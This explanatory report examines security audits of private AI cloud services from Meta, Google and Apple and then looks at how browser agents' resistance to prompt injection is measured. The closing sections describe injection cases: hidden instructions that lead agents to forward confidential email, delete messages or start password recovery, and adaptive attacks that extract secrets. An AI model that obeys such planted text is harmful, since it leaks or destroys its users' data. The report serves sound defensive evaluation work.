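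Neither firm examined Fastly. This gap may have been hard to avoid, since an auditor hired by Meta may have no right to inspect Fastly's servers. But it limits what WhatsApp's users can learn from the audits, because the promise that nobody can single them out depends on Fastly.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, for requests that need more computing power than a phone has. Ten consultants from NCC Group reviewed it between April and September 2025. They spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 preparing a public summary. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) appeared on November 11, the day Google announced the system.

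*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 findings, of which three were rated medium risk, four low and four informational. The main privacy problem was that Google might be able to link a request to a user by comparing when different servers handled it, especially if few other people were using the system. Google replied that heavy use of the system makes such matching difficult. Several other findings concerned attacks that could make the service unavailable. The summary's opening pages call the risk of these attacks low, but the table of findings rates two of them medium.

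NCC Group's review of Google's system found nothing of high severity, but it excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps that use the system. A diagram in Google's technical brief places the servers that handle requests on their way to the model inside such enclaves. At WhatsApp, Trail of Bits found the flaw in the enclave's settings, and another high-severity flaw in how the enclave starts up, in this kind of component. NCC Group's review is therefore little evidence of whether Google's enclaves have similar flaws, and it does not show that Google's system is safer than Meta's.

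NCC Group's access was also more limited. Its consultants lacked permission to use Google's internal tools, so to check that crashing programs did not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google staff crashed the programs. They did what they called a "light-touch" review of more than 370 connections to other Google services, with little background on what each service did. Anderson and colleagues disclose these limits, which makes the report more useful than a clean verdict that left them out.

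The public summary marks all 11 findings as "Reported" and none as fixed. Google said it was working on them, and NCC Group understood that some related bugs already had fixes. But the summary does not show that anyone outside Google had confirmed a fix for any of the 11 by launch, as the WhatsApp auditors had for most of their findings.

NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited what a rogue employee could do. It also wrote that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data if it decided to. The firm considered this unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the data and there is no practical way to run a large model on data that stays encrypted. At the time, only Google and auditors it let into its internal systems could check whether anyone had tampered with the components.

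### Does the review cover Google's planned memory?

Private AI Compute originally erased everything when a task ended. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on September 23, introduced a "persistent memory layer" that would let an assistant remember things across sessions and devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will keep each user's information in encrypted storage, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the assistant needs the information, an enclave will decrypt it temporarily, save anything new, and encrypt it again.

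NCC Group's 2025 review does not cover this design. The servers it assessed were never supposed to write user data to disk, so there was no stored memory to examine. The review could not have tested how a second device obtains the keys, or what remains on the server after a user deletes something.

An attacker who compromised an enclave in the original system could see only the requests it was handling at the time, but with memory, they might see months of a person's history whenever the enclave decrypted it. The AMD platform that the 2025 review excluded would then protect much more data.

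Pogorelec reports that Google has published an updated technical brief and the results of an independent audit. The article does not name the auditor or say what was covered, so the audit could be a new review of the memory or NCC Group's 2025 report. Google describes uses such as continuing a conversation on another device as possibilities rather than available features, so a review of the finished design could still take place before launch.

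### Does it matter that the client pays?

In all three audits, the company under review hired the auditor. Such a client usually has influence over scope and publication, and it also decides whether to hire the same firm again. NCC Group's *Reports*, a selection of the firm's public cryptography work, lists a WhatsApp review every year from 2023 to 2025 and Google reviews in 2024 and 2025. Five people worked on both the WhatsApp report and Google's. This is probably partly because few people know the technology well, but a firm with repeat clients has a reason to keep those clients happy.

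Payment does not seem to have softened the auditors' findings. Trail of Bits told Meta that insiders could have defeated its central promise, and later described the flaws in public. NCC Group wrote that WhatsApp users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in software that outsiders cannot inspect. Both reports list what Meta declined to fix and why. Security firms also depend on their reputation for finding flaws, and a firm that missed an obvious one would look bad if the other reported it.

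The client's control over scope is a bigger concern than auditors' timidity. Even an honest auditor cannot report flaws in a component that the client has excluded, and Google's review shows how much an exclusion can matter. The client may have good reasons for an exclusion, such as a limited budget or a separate review of the component. Readers can allow for an exclusion if the report states it, as these reports did. They are more likely to miss it if they see only the company's statement that independent experts reviewed its product.

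The evidence is hard to judge mainly because the client controls publication. NCC Group's WhatsApp report still has "Client Confidential" at the foot of its pages, presumably left over from a version meant only for Meta. Outsiders can't see what changed between Trail of Bits' March draft and the August report, apart from the record of fixes. They also see only the audits that companies agree to release, and companies are probably more willing to release those that ended well. Nobody outside the industry knows how many others, like the review of Recall by Microsoft's unnamed vendor, have stayed private.

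## What do published code and a public research environment add?

The auditors of WhatsApp's and Google's systems could read code that the public could not, so everyone else depended on the reports the companies chose to release. Apple, by contrast, publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. When a request to Apple Intelligence, the company's collection of AI features, is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, these servers handle it. Anyone with a suitable Mac can run a copy of the software and attack it.

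PCC, like WhatsApp's Private Processing, has to read requests to answer them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement of June 10, 2024, set five requirements to keep them private:

- The servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so users do not have to rely on company policy.
- Apple's staff have no special access that gets around the guarantees, even during an outage.
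- An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system.
- Researchers can verify these guarantees, and can confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

Apple calls the last requirement verifiable transparency. It includes release match.

### How a phone checks a server

1. Apple finishes a version of the server software and adds the fingerprints of all its code to a public transparency log. Apple cannot later remove the entry without leaving a trace.
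2. Apple publishes the software itself, including the operating system and applications, as files that are ready to run.
3. A researcher checks the fingerprints of those files against the log.
4. When somebody makes a request, the phone receives a list of a few available servers, each with an attestation of the software it is running.
5. The phone checks that each server has a valid hardware certificate and that the log lists its software. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can read it.

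A server running unlisted software therefore receives nothing it can decrypt. To run a version that copied people's messages, Apple would have to list that version publicly, break its own hardware protections, or change the phone's software to skip the check.

Researchers can examine the phone's software too. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026) reverse-engineered the relevant programs on a Mac and an iPhone. They found that the devices use the published protocol, and identified the program that validates each server's attestation.

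The scheme guarantees that outsiders can inspect each version, but not that they can do so before it is used. Apple committed to publishing each version within 90 days of its log entry, or when the related software updates come out, if that is sooner. A new version could therefore handle real requests for weeks before outsiders could read it. Apple also states in its bounty guidelines that PCC server software "does not have beta releases", so outsiders get no preview. However, Apple cannot quietly replace the files before publishing them, because their fingerprints are already in the public log.

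### Who got access before the 2024 launch

In the weeks after the June announcement, Apple gave outside auditors and selected security researchers early access to Private Cloud Compute resources. On October 24 it opened the same resources to everyone, as described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple Intelligence launched the following week, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares Private Cloud Compute resources for researchers, expands Bug Bounty rewards*.

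The invited group may have had as long as four months, but Apple did not name any of its members or report any of their findings in its October post. The public had only days, which is very little time to examine an operating system. Apple gave outsiders much better tools than Microsoft did for the redesigned Recall, but far less time.

The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs the PCC server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to browse the log and check its consistency, download any listed release, start it, and send requests to demonstration models. They can also modify the software and pause it with debugging tools, which nobody outside Apple could do on a live server. The VRE includes a virtual version of the Secure Enclave Processor, the chip component that protects a device's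 keys. Apple had never before offered researchers a way to study that component.

Apple released source code for only some parts of PCC, under a limited-use licence that allows people to analyse it. Apple named four projects:

- CloudAttestation builds and checks the servers' attestations.
- Thimble includes the program on the user's device that enforces the log check.
- splunkloggingd filters the logs that a server can send out.
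- srd_tools contains the software for the VRE.

For everything else, researchers have to work from compiled programs. Dittmar and colleagues point out that these programs lack symbols, the function names that make compiled code much easier to follow.

Apple also extended its bug bounty to PCC, with these maximum rewards in October 2024:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
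| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that gets request data, or sensitive information about requests, out of the protected system | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover, from such a position | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

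### The flaw Drinor Selmanaj found

In 2026 an outsider, Drinor Selmanaj, used the VRE to find a flaw in software that Apple had been running on its live servers. Selmanaj is the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-20685, and Apple paid him $150,000 for it.

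Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) places the flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server when it starts. The program did not properly check where it was writing files, so an attacker who interfered at that stage could change how the server behaved afterwards. In the VRE, Selmanaj made a server send its internal logs to an outside machine.

The logs showed which app made a request, the type of task, and the length of the prompt, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Neither account lists prompt text among the leaked data. But a record that someone's health app sent a long request at 3 a.m. could still be sensitive if an attacker could connect it to a person, which PCC's other protections should make difficult.

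The flaw most directly broke Apple's promise that only audited logs and metrics, specified in advance, could leave a server. It also weakened the attestation check, because attestations did not cover files on the writable part of a server's disk. A phone would not have detected any difference between an altered server and a clean one. Trail of Bits had found a similar gap at WhatsApp.

Apple's public explanation in the catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), is three sentences long. It states that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might be able to leak sensitive information, and that release 5E290.3 fixes the problem with better validation. The entry attributes the severity score of 6.5 out of 10 to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, though Cyber Security News attributes it to Apple. The reward equals the 2024 maximum for getting data out from a privileged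 network position, so Apple seems to have taken the report seriously.

Selmanaj tested only in Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE). Apple's fix confirms that the flaw was in the real server software, but nobody has shown that an outsider could have reached the position on Apple's network needed to exploit it.

The catalogue lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected. If that is true, the flaw was open to public inspection from October 24, 2024 until the fix. The catalogue entry appeared on May 18, 2026, so that period lasted just under 19 months at most. It could have been much shorter, because neither the entry nor Sentry's post gives a date for Selmanaj's report, and companies often list all earlier versions without checking each one.

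Part of the problem was visible in the source code. Sentry points out that a function meant to validate the relevant configuration was empty in the published version. An experienced reader of that file would probably have wondered why. So the VRE let someone with no contract or invitation find a serious flaw that no phone user could have detected, but it did not ensure that anyone would find it quickly.

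### Do the live servers behave like the published software?

Apple's Virtual Research Environment closely but not exactly reproduces a Private Cloud Compute server. Apple adapted the kernel and start-up process to run in a virtual machine, and the environment uses demonstration models. A single virtual machine also cannot reproduce how Apple's data centres distribute requests among many servers.

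Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service instead. They turned off security protections on a Mac so they could alter what it sent, and focused on the tokens that prove a device may use PCC. Each device holds a long-lived token, exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, and attaches one of these to each request. Cryptography prevents Apple from linking the tokens to the user's account.

The servers were less strict than Apple's published material suggested:

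| Published description or code | What the live servers did |
|---|---|
| A one-time token is for a single request | They accepted the same token between two and five times |
| The server verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived one | They accepted tokens from two different Macs together |
| The server checks the signature on the long-lived token | They accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros |

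These findings do not expose anyone's messages. The tokens mainly protect Apple from people who overuse the service, and a request still needed a valid one-time token. Dittmar and colleagues reported the problems to Apple, which thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The missing signature check matters mainly because it suggests that reading published code is not enough. The check is in the source code Apple published, and a reviewer who had read only that code would have reported that PCC performs it. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that Apple had apparently not activated it. A setting may explain this. Apple's security guide includes a chapter on server properties that Apple can change while the servers run, according to the chapter list recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. A reviewer therefore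 needs to know the live servers' settings as well as their software version, as with Chrome or Windows.

The same study tested whether PCC's answers depended on a user's earlier requests and found that they did not. This is consistent with Apple's promise to keep no data, but it can't prove that Apple deletes the data.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

An attestation identifies a program but does not describe what it does. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports an experiment on this gap. Its subject is Apple Reference Image, which certifies photographs as genuine and requires PCC to process the original sensor data.

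They wrote two server programs on their own computers. Both resized and re-encoded a photograph and returned it, but the second secretly kept information from which somebody could reconstruct a small version of the picture. They listed both programs in a simulated transparency log. For each of 27 photographs, both programs passed the simulated phone's checks and returned identical files.

The second program kept a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a neural network how to adjust itself during training. In the simple network they used, each neuron multiplies the pixel values *x* by a set of weights and adds a number called the bias. If *g* is the gradient for the bias, the gradient for the weights is *g* times *x*. Anyone who has both gradients can divide the weight gradient by *g* to get *x*, the picture, provided *g* is not zero. The gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, and a 64-by-64-pixel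 version of the photograph could be reconstructed from it almost perfectly. A company could truthfully say that it had deleted the photograph while keeping a file that was nearly as revealing.

The experiment is weaker evidence about PCC itself. Husain and Nguyen used none of Apple's software and do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. They also approved the dishonest program themselves, whereas Apple would have to publish such a program, and a researcher might then notice the code that stores the gradient. Their program wrote to an ordinary disk, but a PCC server discards the keys to its data volume whenever it restarts, so a hidden gradient would also need a way out of the server. The experiment does show that a log protects people only if somebody competent reads what it lists.

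Reading compiled software is slow, and Apple's source code helps less than it could because, as Dittmar and colleagues found, PCC does not offer reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file, so a reviewer can read the source and then confirm that the released program came from it. *They don't care about this* (2026) found that reproducible builds were also the exception among 115 projects that use enclaves or similar protected environments.

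Nobody outside Apple seems to know how many people have read PCC's software closely. More than a year after the public release, Dittmar and colleagues knew of no deep research on Apple Intelligence and PCC except Apple's own. They found that people had used the VRE for other purposes, such as running a virtual iPhone. Others may have examined PCC, found nothing and published nothing, as may have happened with Recall.

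AI tools could make such reading take much less work, but Apple still wants a person to check the results. Apple complains that it receives many AI-generated reports without the required proof, and it may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send invalid ones.

### Hardware and Apple's SOC 3 audit

Researchers who inspect the software also have to trust the hardware. The server's hardware signs the attestation, so somebody who tampered with a chip before it reached the data centre might be able to produce a valid attestation for software the server was not running. Researchers can't buy a PCC server and take it apart to check for tampering.

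Apple therefore relies on controls over its supply chain. According to its June 2024 announcement, it photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case and activating a switch that detects tampering. Several Apple teams inspect the server again when it arrives, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues the certificate that phones check for.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audits this process under SOC 3, a standard in which a company's management states that its controls worked and an auditor gives an opinion on that statement. Apple publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. In the latest report on Apple's list as of July 2026, Ernst & Young (2026) concluded that the controls had been effective from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026.

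The audit covers how Apple provisions PCC servers (prepares and approves them for use), how it keeps verifying them, and how it protects information inside them. It leaves out several things that users might expect an audit of PCC to include:

- Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.
- It did not examine iPhones or other user devices, so it did not test whether phones really refuse unlisted servers.
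- Three outside companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, provide physical security at some data centres, and the auditors did not evaluate their work.

In an audit like this, the auditor checks whether a company followed its procedures and does not search its code for flaws. The flaw Selmanaj found was probably present for much or all of the audited year. This does not contradict the auditor's opinion, which lists vulnerabilities in technology among the things that controls may fail to prevent. The audit and the VRE therefore cover different risks. Researchers can look for flaws in the code but not in the chips, and auditors can check how Apple handles its servers without reading much of the code that runs on them.

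Anyone can download the report, but it is intended only for Apple, participants in its research device programme and business customers. Under a notice at the front, other readers may not rely on it or refer publicly to Ernst & Young in connection with it.

### The move to Google Cloud

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company had worked with Google to build new models using Gemini technology, and the most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud. Apple kept its five requirements and sole control over which software its devices trust.

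Google's hardware is quite different from Apple's. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the system, which combines Intel and NVIDIA processors that isolate data during use with Google's own Titan security chip. Apple said it guards against tampering by keeping a public-style ledger, append-only and cryptographically verifiable, of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so subverting one vendor's chip would not be enough to fake it. But users now depend on more companies, and most of the earlier research and auditing concerned servers built on Apple's chips. The latest SOC 3 audit period ended before Apple announced the expansion.

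Apple also disclosed that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so some users' requests could have gone to servers that did not yet have every protection. In July, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that iOS 26 and iOS 27 would ask permission before sending data there. Users can learn from a permission request where their data is going, but not which protections are missing.

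Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google Cloud version, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It gave no date for most of this, but said an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow "later this year". InfoQ (2026) reported the same plan in July.

Apple does not appear to have delivered these materials by the time iOS 27 shipped, or by early December 2026. The evidence is indirect. ConductAtlas's list of the security guide's chapters, recorded in the second half of 2026, includes many new topics, such as AI agents and image generation, but no chapter named for Google Cloud. In November, Husain and Nguyen still relied on Apple's June announcement to describe the Google version. Apple may have added material under another heading or shared it privately with researchers, and it has until the end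 of December to keep its promise.

Even if it does, customers will have had iOS 27 before the public could inspect this part of the system. In 2024 Apple opened its research tools a few days before launch, but in 2026 it seems to have launched first. Google also launched Private AI Compute first, planning to allow deeper independent verification over time.

The promised research servers could eventually let outsiders test a live machine with the real processors, start-up process and models, which the VRE, a virtual machine on a Mac, cannot fully reproduce. Apple plans to offer this access through its bounty programme but has not said who will qualify, how long they can use a server, or whether they will get a new version before customers do.

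## How can an AI agent's resistance to hostile instructions be tested before launch?

To test whether an AI agent will follow a stranger's instructions, a researcher has to try attacks and count how many work. Reading code can reveal a missing signature check, but it does not show how a trained model will respond to prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Trail of Bits left out of its WhatsApp audit.

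### Why success is a rate

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to draft replies to the morning's email. The agent's model chooses each action based on both the user's request and the text of the messages it opens. In an example from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, one message looks like a supplier's enquiry but also contains instructions in white text that the user can't see. The instructions are to forward any email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the model treats them as part of its task, it forwards the emails from the user's own account, which gives the mail service no reason to block them.

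Some defences against hostile instructions are fixed rules in ordinary software. In the 2025 pilot of its browser agent, Anthropic blocked the agent from several categories of website, including financial services. A tester can check such a rule with ordinary software tests, because the rule has failed if the agent opens a blocked bank's site.

Other defences rely on trained models. Developers train the agent to ignore planted instructions, and they add classifiers, which are smaller models that scan web pages for attacks or check each action before the agent takes it. The same attack can fail nine times against these defences and work on the tenth, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and small changes to a page can alter the result.

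### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest value of *p* compatible with that result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

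If 100 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If agents then read pages carrying such attacks a million times, as many as 30,000 attacks could succeed. If 3,000 test attacks all fail, the limit falls to 0.1%, or 1,000 successes per million. To show that fewer than one attack in a million works, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

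Small tests are much better at exposing a weak agent than at proving one safe. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time against Anthropic's first browser agent without its new safeguards. At that rate, ten independent attempts have a 93% chance of at least one success. A company therefore has little excuse for missing a weakness of that size, even if no affordable test could prove its agent safe.

Repeated attack attempts are seldom independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100. Some targets were presumably much easier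 than others, so attackers got through quickly on those and kept failing on the rest. For the same reason, 100 attempts in each of 30 scenarios provide much less evidence than one attempt in each of 3,000 different scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, but attackers try to raise it. Anyone with a subscription can practise on their own account, discard the failures, and use only the version that works. Suppose 10,000 test attempts all fail, which puts the success rate below 0.03%. An attacker then finds a new wording that works 40% of the time and gets it onto pages that agents read a million times. About 400,000 of those attacks would succeed, compared with at most 300 at the tested rate, because the 0.03% limit applies only to the kinds of attack that were tested.

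### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

To measure how much an attacker's ability to adapt matters, researchers have tested the same defences twice, first with a fixed list of attacks and then with an attacker who revises each attempt after seeing the result. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) reports that developers of the basic defences had generally tested them against fixed sets of handwritten injections. It also reports that a model trained on known attacks might still fail against an attack it had not seen, even in the same scenario.

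*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change the text given to the model. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. An automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human red-teamers also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

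The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller in some studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences, using two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These models are far weaker than the ones in most consumer agents, so the rates are poor evidence about products. But a company that chose its defence based on the fixed-attack results could easily have chosen a weak one.

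Larger models have failed such tests too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all three of its secrets.

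Only one defence prevented every leak, a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But checking for a leak is easier than most of what an agent's protections must do. A program can search an answer for a known secret, but it cannot easily tell whether the user wanted a particular email forwarded. Fixed rules work best where a company can state exactly what the agent must never do.

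Research on browser agents is less developed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) cites one earlier study that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it tested, but describes adaptive testing of web agents as still limited in scope. Its own adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds against each defence and sees either the defence's explanations or the agent's responses and actions. The study also includes an attacker who never queries the target and instead reuses pages refined against a different agent. An attacker could prepare for an unreleased product this way by practising on a competitor's agent.

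### Anthropic's figures from pilot to general release

Anthropic has published an unusually long series of attack rates for its browser agent. The blog post *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* praises the company for this and complains that most vendors publish none.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent was set to act without asking for approval. New safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one test before the safeguards were added, the agent deleted emails because a message posing as one from the user's employer asked it to. The safeguards stopped that attack.

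Anthropic also reported that the safeguards cut the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack from 35.7% to 0%, but it did not say how many attempts it had made. The 35.7% could represent 10 successes in 28 attempts, for example, and no successes in 28 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 10%.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Anthropic also considered the rate too high for a wide release and said it wanted to get much closer to zero first. It opened the agent to all Max plan subscribers that November and to every paying customer in 2026.

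| Model and test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025: 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025: adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, 2026: adaptive attacker, 129 web environments kept out of training | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5, retested in 2026 with stronger attacks | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the best safeguards of November 2025 |
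| Opus 5, same 2026 attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, same 2026 attacks | Not stated | 0.3% |

The two results for Opus 4.5 show how much a rate depends on the attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with the same November 2025 safeguards, the model scored 1.4% that month and 16.7% in the later test, which used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic also changed its grading and how the model reasoned during the test, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference. But the new grading would have lowered the rate, because it produced fewer false positives. A customer who read the November figure as the risk from a skilled attacker would probably have been far too optimistic.

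Anthropic did not present 1.4% as safe, and wrote in November 2025 that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". According to Anthropic, the chart behind that figure covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result. At up to 100 attempts per environment, each result may cover only a few dozen different environments.

By 2026 the original test had become too easy. None of its attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models at the time, even without the added safeguards, so the company retired it. Fable 5's 0.3% rate on the stronger test would mean 3,000 successes in a million attacks that reached the model, though Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Opus 5's measured rate was 0%, but the text of the launch post does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot work out how high the true rate could be.

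The rates also count only attacks that the model encountered, and an agent that takes a different route through a website may never load the hostile text. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, for instance, but a larger share of those succeeded. The rates measure the model's resistance, but a user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack.

Other results for Opus 5 are consistent with a large improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were an independent sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones. TechFeed reports results from a broader test of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5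 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report published with the model, described Opus 5.5 as similar to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included.

An agent can resist attacks in one product and fail to resist them in another. According to Anthropic figures reproduced by Superalign, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

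To reproduce any of these numbers, outsiders would need Anthropic to share the attacks, the test websites, the number of attempts, the exact safeguards and settings, and the rules for what counts as a success. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the attacks private, since publishing them would help attackers. Even Anthropic could not repeat the November 2025 test exactly, because the model that graded the results is no longer available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 acknowledges that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

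### What outsiders found after launch

In 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. It found that a planted instruction could make Comet start password recovery for the user's Gmail account, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, published that August. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Comet remained vulnerable. A fix that blocks the reported wording may fail against slightly different wording, so a tester has to try variations as well as repeat the original attack.

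OpenAI, which makes the AI browser Atlas, admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder. If so, companies can't treat each successful injection as a bug that one update will fix. They also need to decide what rate of successful injections they will accept.

In March 2026, OpenAI set one such threshold for outside reports to its safety bug bounty. A researcher who hijacks an agent through planted text must show that the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The hijacking rule keeps out reports of flukes, but it would also exclude an attack that works 5% of the time, which would succeed 50,000 times in a million exposures. Even an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of ten-attempt tests, so whether a report qualifies could depend on how many times the researcher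 and the company each try the attack.

Outside testers also find dangers that prompt injection tests would miss. On July 25, 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that they combined a flaw in image-handling software on OpenAI's public forum with a weakness in its sign-in system. The accounts were connected to other services, including OpenAI's internal code. To prove they had this access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had an employee's coding agent submit a proposed change to that code. They did not have to trick the model, because they controlled the account and the agent treated their instructions as the user's.

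EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that a collaboration between OpenAI and Hacktron, announced on November 6, will assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. This is a sensible thing to assess in agents, because each account a user connects makes them more useful and more dangerous. However, the article does not mention access to unreleased products or a right for Hacktron to publish its findings.

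Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement with the company Cathedral, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. OpenAI calls this an "internal security sprint". Both arrangements bring in people from outside OpenAI, but neither announcement shows that customers will learn what these people find.

### The access testers need

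Testers need the whole product, including every safeguard that customers will have. On Anthropic's stronger test, the bare Opus 5 model let through 3.8% of attacks, while the product with its classifiers let through none. Testing the model alone would have made the product look less secure than it was. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar layer for a set of always-on agents, a separate check before an agent acts. Testers should also be able to switch each layer off, because a product that depends on one classifier may become much weaker once an attacker gets past that classifier.

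The agent also needs accounts with real permissions, because testers cannot find out whether an attack would make it send an email if it is unable to send any. The accounts should contain invented messages and payment cards, and the testers should control the websites that host the hostile pages, so that a successful attack harms nobody. Ordinary previews are poorly suited to this kind of testing. Anthropic recommended that people in its pilot start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. This was good advice for volunteers, but it kept them away from the conditions an attacker would look for.

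Testers need a fixed version because they cannot combine results from different versions. If 1,500 attacks fail, the company changes a classifier, and another 1,500 fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.2% for each version. It would be 0.1% if the tester had made all 3,000 attempts on the same version. The tested version therefore has to match the release in the model, the classifiers, the agent's standing instructions and the approval settings.

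Whether testers can make enough attempts depends mostly on the company's permission. If one attempt takes two minutes, 3,000 attempts take 100 hours on one account or five hours on 20 accounts. The company's usage limits or abuse detection could stop such a test on the first day, so testers need higher limits and a safe harbor that covers automated attacks. They also need to see how the agent responded and which safeguard stopped an attack, or they cannot adapt as a persistent attacker would. People should do some of the testing, since Anthropic found in 2025 that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

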